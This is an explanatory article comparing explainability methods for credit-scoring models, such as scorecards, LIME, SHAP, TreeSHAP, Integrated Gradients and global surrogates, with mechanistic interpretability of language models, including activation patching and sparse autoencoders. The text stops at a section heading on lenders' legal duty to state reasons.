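# What Credit-Scoring Explainability Can and Cannot Teach the Interpretation of Frontier AI Models

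## Credit scoring and language models: the background

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a loan. US lenders have automated it for decades. US law requires a lender who refuses someone credit to state the specific reasons. When the models were simple, staff could take those reasons directly from the model. Many lenders have since moved, or want to move, to machine-learning models whose reasons nobody can read directly. Most of these lenders therefore rely, at least partly, on methods that compute an explanation after the model has produced a score.

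Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar difficulty. Their developers design a training process that produces a network of billions of numbers, but what those numbers do together is largely unknown. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside two older lines of work. One is building models simple enough to understand. The other is explaining single decisions of models too complex for that, with tools such as SHAP (which divides a model's output among its inputs) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the complex one's outputs near a single case). Lenders use both. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim more broadly to find out how a network solves a whole class of problems, but they too have to show that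 an explanation is true of the model and not just plausible.

### What a credit score predicts

A credit score predicts one event, which the developers define in advance. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues used 10,459 records of home-equity credit lines from FICO, the US credit-score company, and the event was being more than 90 days overdue at any time within 24 months. The inputs mostly describe past borrowing, such as late payments, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts and recent applications. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) explains that the score primarily ranks applicants by relative risk, while actual default rates move with the economy.

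The traditional form of the model is the scorecard, a table of points. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two of them from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, and their account shows each step. The developer first cuts every input variable into ranges, or bins, and computes for each bin its weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{WoE}(B) = \ln \frac{\text{share of all non-defaulters who fall in } B}{\text{share of all defaulters who fall in } B}$$

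In a first cut of monthly income, the lowest bin (up to 2,692 dollars) held 13.1 percent of the borrowers who did not default and 17.6 percent of those who did. Its weight of evidence is ln(0.131/0.176), about −0.30, and the minus sign marks a bin with more than its share of defaults. Logistic regression then fits one coefficient $w_j$ to each input variable, so that the log-odds of repayment are a plain sum:

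$$\ln \frac{P(\text{no default})}{P(\text{default})} = b + \sum_j w_j \, \mathrm{WoE}_j$$

The last step is to change the scale. Poretschkin and Naeven start every applicant at 600 points and multiply each term by 20/ln 2, about 28.9, so each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. The table applies their hand-built scorecard to an invented applicant.

| Input variable | Applicant | Points | Best possible | Points lost |
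|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 95 percent | −27 | 26 | 53 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | one | −14 | 8 | 22 |
| Monthly income | 4,000 dollars | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| Mortgages and other property loans | none | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | none | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | none | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The applicant scores 563, and a perfect file would score 651. The gap of 88 points is 4.4 doublings of the odds, so the applicant's odds of repayment are about 21 times lower. If the lender declines the application, the reasons are in the last column, in order, and they are exactly what the model computed. The lender must still choose a baseline, and could measure the shortfall against an average applicant instead of a perfect one, as Bücker and colleagues do.

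The scorecard is not fully transparent, though, because inspecting its arithmetic may not reveal why developers chose its input variables. FinRegLab points out that developers often choose between several nearly identical variables (four versions of "highest card limit", in its example) without documenting what they left out or quite knowing which risk each version captures.

### Models that cannot be read off, and the case for avoiding them

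A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of thresholds. Boosted trees, commonly implemented with XGBoost, add up the results of up to thousands of such trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Card utilization may appear in hundreds of them, each time in combination with other variables. In FinRegLab's example, a recent missed payment on a card the customer hardly uses may signal much less risk than one on a card in constant use. A points table with one entry for "recent missed payment" cannot represent this difference. Neural networks instead pass inputs through layers of intermediate quantities that each blend many inputs, which makes them hard to interpret too. The number of input variables also grows, from dozens to thousands in some lenders' models.

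A variable's contribution then has to be measured by comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example. Among applicants alike in everything else, the probability of default is 10 percent, and information about this applicant's card balances raises it to 20 percent. The odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, so the balances contribute ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. Positive values here point towards default, whereas in the scorecard they point away from it. A scorecard gives everyone in the same bin the same contribution, but in a boosted model the contribution depends on the rest of the applicant's file and on how the balances are removed for the comparison. This example removes them by averaging over the balances that otherwise similar people have, and setting the balance to zero instead would give a different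 answer.

Lenders respond in two ways, and most combine them. They constrain the model so that people can follow it, or they keep a complex model and apply post hoc tools, which analyse a finished model without altering it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions require the first approach. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because one that did could simply replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its user cannot tell which ones. She also finds that complex models usually perform little better than simple ones when the data are structured and the input variables are meaningful. Her best-known example comes from criminal justice, where a model of three rules about age and past offences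 predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors.

The evidence from credit scoring partly supports Rudin. On the FICO data, Bücker and colleagues found that boosted trees and other complex models beat the scorecard only slightly, and that the best performer was a logistic regression with smooth curves in place of bins. They attribute this to the simple tabular data and careful manual preparation, and they expect complex models to pull ahead as lenders add bank-transaction records. FinRegLab also reports that banks see real gains from complex models, especially for applicants with little credit history. Rudin's empirical claim therefore depends on the kind of data, and it could weaken even within lending.

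### Who needs the explanation

A rejected applicant needs a few reasons, specific enough to reveal a mistake in the file, such as a default on a student loan the person never had, or to suggest what to change before applying again. An explanation of the whole model would not help the applicant. The model validator, a specialist independent of the developers, does need to understand the whole model, including whether its relationships make sense as credit risk and whether it will perform well on applicants unlike those in the training data. Bank supervisors need evidence that the lender explained the rejection and validated the model properly, and they may also judge the rejection notices. FinRegLab observes that if a reason is too vague for the applicant to spot an error, an examiner is likely to find it non-compliant too.

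A method that works for one of these people can fail another. A ranking of the four largest contributions may be enough for a notice but not show a validator how the model would treat a new type of applicant. People interpreting language models need something closer to what the validator needs. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predict what they will do in untested situations, and change specific behaviours.

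### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often use. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's position separately using simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running vector that researchers call the residual stream.

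A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are intermediate values that the model computes anew for each text. Interpretability researchers mostly try to decode activations.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active for several unrelated things. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the parts engineers built are not the natural units of the network's computation. A leading explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. A network that represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions can therefore store more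 concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference, as long as only a few are active at once.

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The researchers found that units for Dallas promoted units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut from Dallas to the answer. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units from a parallel question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step in this one prompt. By their own estimate, the researchers gained satisfying insight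 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

The intervention belongs to a family of experiments called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the first and save its activations.
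3. Run the second, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other layers.

Patching values from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted values into a working prompt tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, and an experimenter who tried only that would wrongly conclude that A plays no role. If either A or B suffices, an experimenter who only tried breaking A would make the same mistake, because the behaviour would not change. This second case occurs in real models, where some attention heads act as backups when the main head fails. In one study, they compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. Patching also reveals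 only what differs between the two prompts. If both call for a city, for example, it won't reveal which part of the network determines that the answer should be a city.

### The sparse autoencoder

If neurons are the wrong units, something has to supply better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to Pythia models. The version below, with separate weights for its two halves, follows He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Let $x$ be a vector of $n$ activations. The encoder turns it into a code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder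 turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so most entries of the code can be exactly zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the language model's activation space. These directions are the learned features, and the code gives the strength of each one in the present text. Training minimises

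$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of the code's entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. He and colleagues trained with a newer penalty that counts only the non-zero entries, so it does not push strong signals to be weaker. For a code of (3, 0, 1), the older penalty is 4 and the newer one is 2. For Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they trained lists of about 16,000 and 65,000 learned features, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time.

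Some of the learned features are easy to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found one that was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Two other features responded to apostrophes in other contexts, such as "they'll" and "don't". However, the loss doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful or whether the language model computes with these directions. People or other models label the features later. Researchers also choose how many features the list contains, and a longer list tends to split a concept into finer pieces. When He and colleagues tested two lists on attention outputs, the larger one recovered the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one, and they suspect this splitting is the reason.

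### Faithful, stable, manipulable

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, not just the model's outputs. In the rearrest data that Rudin discusses, criminal history and age correlate with race, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce most predictions of a model that never receives race as an input. She criticises journalists at the news organisation ProPublica for fitting a linear model that depended on race to the COMPAS scores and concluding that COMPAS also depended on race. Sharkey and colleagues describe a clearer case from language-model research, in which a small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method based on waves. An explanation based on ordinary carrying would have predicted every correct sum but been wrong about how the network computed it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack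 of any accepted measure of faithfulness among the field's main problems.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose an applicant has −15 points for card utilization and −14 for a late payment, and the lender compares these with the averages for a random sample of people who narrowly passed. If those averages are 1 and 3 points, the shortfalls are 16 and 17, and the late payment comes first. If a second sample from the same group averages 3 and 2, the shortfalls are 18 and 16, and utilization comes first, even though the applicant, the model and the question are the same. Comparing the applicant with a different group, such as everyone who passed easily, would be a new question, so a new answer would not be a defect. Patching has a similar problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice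 of metric and prompt corruption method could lead to different interpretations in models of up to six billion parameters.

An explanation is manipulable if someone can change it to suit themselves without changing the model's decisions. Suppose the lender in the table above replaces card utilization with ten near copies (last month's figure, the quarterly average and so on) and divides its points equally among them. The 53 lost points become ten losses of 5.3. The late payment now tops the list, followed by income and property loans, and utilization first appears in fourth place, although the score is unchanged and every entry is arithmetically correct. FinRegLab notes that this dilution also happens unintentionally in models with many variations on one concept. Lenders can regroup the variants before ranking them, but someone can abuse the choice of grouping too.

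### Where the two settings differ

A credit model's input variables have names and definitions before training. An applicant can look up "payments 30–59 days late" in a credit file and dispute it. A language model's learned features start without names, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Poretschkin and Naeven describe this contrast as a scale of how much the data determine. In logistic regression, the data only set the coefficients of a formula people wrote, whereas in a language model they also shape the representation used in the computation.

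The outputs also differ. A credit score is one number, so it is clear what an attribution must divide among the inputs. A language model produces text of any length, so the researcher must first choose which aspect of it to explain. Patching experiments often measure the model's preference for one token over another, such as "Rome" over "Paris", and explaining that preference falls far short of explaining a page of advice.

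The methods also differ in the access they require. Tools such as SHAP and LIME can work from outputs alone, which suits a lender who buys scores from a vendor. Mechanistic interpretability needs the weights, which allow experiments that an outsider cannot run, such as the Texas-for-California swap. The division is not strict, since a bank can inspect decision trees it built itself, and researchers also explain language models from outside. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe methods that, like LIME, approximate the model with a simpler function around a single prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such outside evidence, including a model's own written rationale, as a useful clue but not a mechanistic explanation.

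Given these differences, a lesson from credit scoring carries over to language models only if its premise holds in both settings. Rudin's finding that readable models lose little accuracy depends on structured data with meaningful input variables. Raw text has no such variables, so researchers who are building language models that are readable by design would have to show afresh that little accuracy is lost. Rudin's logical argument requires only that the explanation be a separate, simpler model, which differs from the original somewhere. This premise holds for the Dallas circuit, which Lindsey and colleagues drew from a more readable replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By their own account, the replacement captures the original incompletely, so they made the swap in the original model.

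## How LIME, SHAP and surrogate models explain a credit score

A small invented model is enough to show how the main methods work and where they disagree. It predicts the probability of default from two facts, a recent delinquency ($D$) and high card utilization ($U$), each 1 if true and 0 if not:

$$p(D,U) = 0.05 + 0.10D + 0.05U + 0.20DU$$

| | Low utilization ($U=0$) | High utilization ($U=1$) |
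|---|---|---|
| No recent delinquency ($D=0$) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Recent delinquency ($D=1$) | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The lender has rejected an applicant with a delinquency and high utilization, whose predicted probability of default is 0.40. A delinquency adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk when utilization is low and 30 points when it is high, so the model has no single "effect of delinquency" for the lender to report.

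When there are only four possible cases, anyone can read the whole table, but larger models need diagnostic tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) lists the questions such tools can help answer: what drives the prediction for one applicant, for a group of applicants, or for the model overall. LIME and SHAP start from the single applicant, while a global surrogate describes the whole model.

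### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, so it uses nothing but the model's answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are either on or off. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
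2. Create variations of the case by switching off parts at random.
3. Convert each variation back into the model's own input format and record the model's prediction.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted predictions and present its coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

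$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $G$ is a family of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the case $x$. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\text{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

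Here $z$ is a variation, $z'$ is its on-off list, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. To keep the explanation short, the user allows only $K$ non-zero coefficients. The algorithm uses the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to pick the $K$ parts, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 variations, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop.

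LIME can expose faults that accuracy on held-out data does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out messages. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

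In the credit example, "off" can mean no recent delinquency or low utilization. There are then only four variations, so no sampling is needed. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is

$$g = 0.00 + 0.20D + 0.15U$$

It gives the applicant 0.35 instead of 0.40. Now suppose the applicant's own case has weight 1, each case one change away has weight 0.5, and the case with neither problem has weight 0.1. The fit becomes

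$$g = -0.083 + 0.26D + 0.21U$$

This is closer for the applicant, at 0.387, but it assigns a negative probability of default to someone with a clean file. As the weight on the clean file shrinks to zero, the slopes approach 0.30 and 0.25, the effects of removing one problem and leaving the other. Delinquency ranks first every time, but its slope depends on how large a neighbourhood the analyst chose.

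The poor fit far from the applicant matters for rejections. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written by model-risk staff at the US bank Wells Fargo, treats a rejection as a gap between the applicant and someone the lender would accept. A line fitted near the applicant cannot explain this gap, the paper argues, when the two are far apart and the model curves between them. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled variations and reporting the result to the user.

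### SHAP: an average over orders

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. In SHAP, the players are the input variables and the winnings are the model's output. A value function $v(S)$ gives the output when only the variables in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ variables in the full set $N$, variable $i$ receives

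$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when $i$ joins the variables in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of the variables in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change that $i$ makes over all orders.

Take someone with neither problem as the reference. Adding the delinquency first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15, and adding utilization then raises it to 0.40. In the other order, utilization adds 0.05 and the delinquency adds 0.30. The averages are

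$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20, \qquad \phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.05) = 0.15$$

They add up to the whole gap of 0.35, and each includes half of the extra 0.20 that arises only when both problems are present.

This even split is a convention, though some evidence suggests that people find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Erion and Lee told 34 online participants that a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal division. The study shows only how people assign credit, and a natural convention can still hide how a model behaves. In this model, delinquency adds either 10 or 30 points, never 20. Activation patching would measure the two effects separately, the 10 in a test of sufficiency and the 30 in a test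 of necessity.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties. The textbook chapter *SHAP in Practice* states them for credit models:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.
- Symmetry: two variables that make the same difference in every combination receive the same amount.
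- Dummy: a variable that never makes a difference receives zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions, which includes consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a variable's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, the variable's attribution must not fall. Lundberg and colleagues showed that popular importance measures for trees fail this condition. One such measure is gain, which adds up how much the splits on a variable reduce the model's error. In their example, a symptom's gain fell even though the tree came to depend on it more.

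*SHAP in Practice* prefers SHAP to LIME for credit partly because of the uniqueness theorem. Two LIME runs with different neighbourhood widths give different answers, with no principled reason to prefer either. But the theorem only determines how to divide the output once someone has chosen $v$. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. A credit model is a function of complete applications, whereas Shapley's formula requires a value for every incomplete one, and there are many ways to supply those values. An analyst using SHAP must therefore choose how to treat missing information, just as one using LIME must choose the neighbourhood's width.

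### Absent variables and the reference group

A credit model usually expects a number in every field, so an "unknown" variable has to get a value from somewhere. The simplest source is one reference applicant. Nair and colleagues use this version, called baseline Shapley. With a whole reference group, there are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{-S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

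The marginal version keeps the applicant's values for $S$ and fills the other fields with values from everyone in the group. The conditional version fills them only with values from people who share the applicant's values for $S$. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, then approximate it with the marginal one by assuming that the input variables are independent. When variables are correlated, the two versions can give different attributions. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the card company Discover, uses the marginal version because financial regulation concerns how a specific model uses its inputs.

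The composition of the group can matter just as much. Suppose that half of the reference group has a recent delinquency and low utilization, and the other half has neither problem. Compared with the people who also have a delinquency, the applicant differs only in utilization, which receives the full gap of 0.25. Compared with the rest, the figures are 0.20 and 0.15 as before. Averaging the two comparisons gives

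$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0) = 0.10, \qquad \phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.25) = 0.20$$

Utilization is now the top reason, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same. The two reasons also switch places when contributions are measured in log-odds instead of probabilities. On that scale, which credit modellers usually prefer, delinquency falls from 1.50 to 0.75 and utilization rises from 1.04 to 1.18.

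*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reports how often such reversals happen in a more realistic setting. Its simulation had six groups of credit variables and 400 rejected applicants in each of five runs. It compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the model's trees. Switching from the random comparison group to the similar one gave 32 percent of applicants a different leading reason. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, did so for only about 7 percent, so the choice of comparison group mattered more in this simulation than the model's errors.

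One applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a card limit. The random references also averaged 53 percent utilization, so revolving credit contributed −0.07 units of log-odds, while delinquency contributed the most, at 1.87. The similar references all had a delinquency too, but they averaged only 27 percent utilization. Compared with them, revolving credit contributed the most, at 1.14, and delinquency fell to 0.61. This is an extreme case, chosen for the size of its shift.

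### Computing SHAP for a real model

The Shapley formula sums over every possible set of variables. Fifty variables have about $10^{15}$ sets, so exact calculation is impractical without a shortcut. Nair and colleagues consider baseline Shapley practical up to about 20 variables, which requires roughly a million model evaluations for each applicant.

One shortcut is to sample. The program draws a random order of the variables and a random member of the reference group, then replaces that person's values with the applicant's, one at a time in that order. It records how much each replacement changes the model's output and averages each variable's changes over many draws. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of such methods, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

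Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. It fits a line to the model's outputs for different sets of known variables, but theory fixes the weights. A set with $k$ of the $n$ variables known has weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when no variables are known and when all are, so the line must pass exactly through both the reference output and the applicant's output. In the two-variable example, the other two cases each have weight 0.5. The table compares the result with the two LIME fits.

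| Weights | Slope for $D$ | Slope for $U$ | Fit for the applicant (model: 0.40) | Fit for a clean file (model: 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all equal | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| LIME, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 | −0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Equal weights reproduce the SHAP slopes only because there are two variables; with more, they generally give different slopes. When there are too many sets of variables to try, Kernel SHAP has to sample them, so two runs on the same applicant may not give exactly the same values.

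TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. The original version by Lundberg, Erion and Lee follows an applicant down each tree. It takes the applicant's branch at a split on a known variable, and both branches at a split on an unknown one, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. A naive calculation would repeat this for every possible set of known variables, taking time proportional to $TL2^n$ for $n$ variables and $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each. TreeSHAP tracks all the sets in a single pass, which reduces the time to $TLd^2$, where $d$ is the maximum depth. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input variables took 0.08 seconds.

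A flaw in the branch-weighting rule is that its attributions depend on how the trees are built as well as on what they predict. Suppose 40 percent of the training cases have neither problem, 40 percent have both, and 10 percent have each problem alone. One tree splits on delinquency first and another on utilization first, and both reproduce the four probabilities exactly. For the rejected applicant, the rule gives delinquency 0.1475 and utilization 0.0475 in the delinquency-first tree. In the utilization-first tree, it gives delinquency 0.065 and utilization 0.130, so utilization becomes the top reason.

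A later version of TreeSHAP, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal SHAP values by filling in unknown variables from a reference group. With the training cases as the reference group, it gives 0.11 and 0.085 for both trees. According to *SHAP in Practice*, the standard software uses this method by default if the user supplies the optional reference data, and otherwise approximates conditional SHAP values.

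### Integrated Gradients and Owen values

Neural networks offer another shortcut, because software can quickly compute their gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. The gradient at the applicant's own values is not enough. Consider a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the whole reason the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

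$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method, Integrated Gradients, gives that input its full credit of 1. The attributions also add up to the change in output, and 20 to 300 steps along the line are typically enough to approximate them. In the credit example, increasing $D$ and $U$ together from 0 to 1 gives 0.20 and 0.15, the same as SHAP. But the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, whereas Shapley's formula gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

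Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method satisfying certain axioms. The paper proves the method's uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

Lenders face a more practical obstacle because the output of a boosted-tree model changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Merrill and colleagues, at the lending-technology company ZestFinance, extended the method to models that combine trees with neural networks. They also wanted to explain an applicant's rank instead of the raw output, since a lender who approves a fixed share of applications decides by rank.

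Owen values deal with input variables that belong together. Suppose the lender replaces utilization in the example with two variables, one for each of the last two months, and the model counts utilization as high only if it was high in both months, as it was for this applicant. With a clean file as the reference, ordinary SHAP now gives delinquency 0.167 and each month 0.092. The two months total 0.183, so utilization now gets a larger value than delinquency only because the lender recorded it in two fields. Owen values average only over orders in which the members of a group enter one directly after another. This gives delinquency 0.20 and each month 0.075, so utilization again totals 0.15, as it did before the split. If every variable forms its own group, Owen values are identical to Shapley values, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes.

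Grouping variables also reduces the computation. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) show in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that, for methods of this type, the computation grows with $2^{m+s}$ instead of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, $m$ is the number of groups and $s$ is the size of the group in question. For 40 variables in eight groups of five, this means about 8,000 combinations instead of a trillion.

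If the lender needs only a total for each group, it can treat the group as a single variable. Nair and colleagues did this with a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. For one rejected applicant, three overlapping measures of overdue debt received 31, 17 and 29 percent of the gap, and the age of the credit history received 27 percent. Treated as one variable, overdue debt received 76 percent and was clearly the main reason.

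### Global surrogates: a readable copy of the whole model

Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as a model in its own right, an interpretable approximation of the original. A surrogate model is an approximation of this kind that people fit to a complex model's outputs and then explain in its place. Lenders often call it a proxy model. LIME builds a new surrogate for each applicant, whereas a global surrogate covers all of them:

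1. Collect a sample of applicants like those the model will score.
2. Record the complex model's prediction for each, and set aside who actually defaulted.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard, to those predictions.
4. Check on fresh applicants how closely the copy follows the original.

The readable model in step 3 has to be fitted to the credit model's predictions. If it were fitted to actual defaults, it would be a separate credit model, and its reasons could differ from those of the model that made the decision. Predictions are also less noisy than outcomes. A borrower with a 10 percent risk of default either defaults or does not, but a model that has learned this risk returns 0.10 every time.

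*Conditional Weight of Evidence* tests this advantage, although with boosted trees rather than readable copies. It estimates how much each group of variables added to the evidence of default. Models fitted to the full model's probabilities had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 in log-odds, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for models fitted to actual defaults. But models fitted to the full model's probabilities also reproduce any mistakes in it. This is appropriate when the goal is to explain the full model, though it means that a surrogate cannot show whether the full model's predictions are accurate.

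A global surrogate also depends on who is in the sample. If the four cases in the example are equally common, the best linear surrogate is LIME's equal-weight fit, $0.20D + 0.15U$. It accounts for 86 percent of the variation in the model's predictions. But suppose the lender rejects anyone with a prediction above 0.12. For a person with high utilization and no delinquency, the model predicts 0.10, so the lender accepts, while the surrogate predicts 0.15, which would mean rejection.

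In a sample more like a real portfolio, 70 percent of people have neither problem, 14 percent have only the first, 14 percent have only the second and 2 percent have both. The surrogate still accounts for 82 percent of the variation, but it gives people with both problems a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.40. These people are the most likely to be rejected and to need an explanation, but there are too few of them to influence the fit much.

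## The written record: how lenders came to use these methods

US law gave rejected applicants a right to reasons long before lenders used models that were hard to explain. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the act to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains the rules that implement the act, called Regulation B. Lenders adopted SHAP and similar methods largely to keep meeting this requirement once they could no longer take the reasons directly from the model.

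### The duty to state reasons

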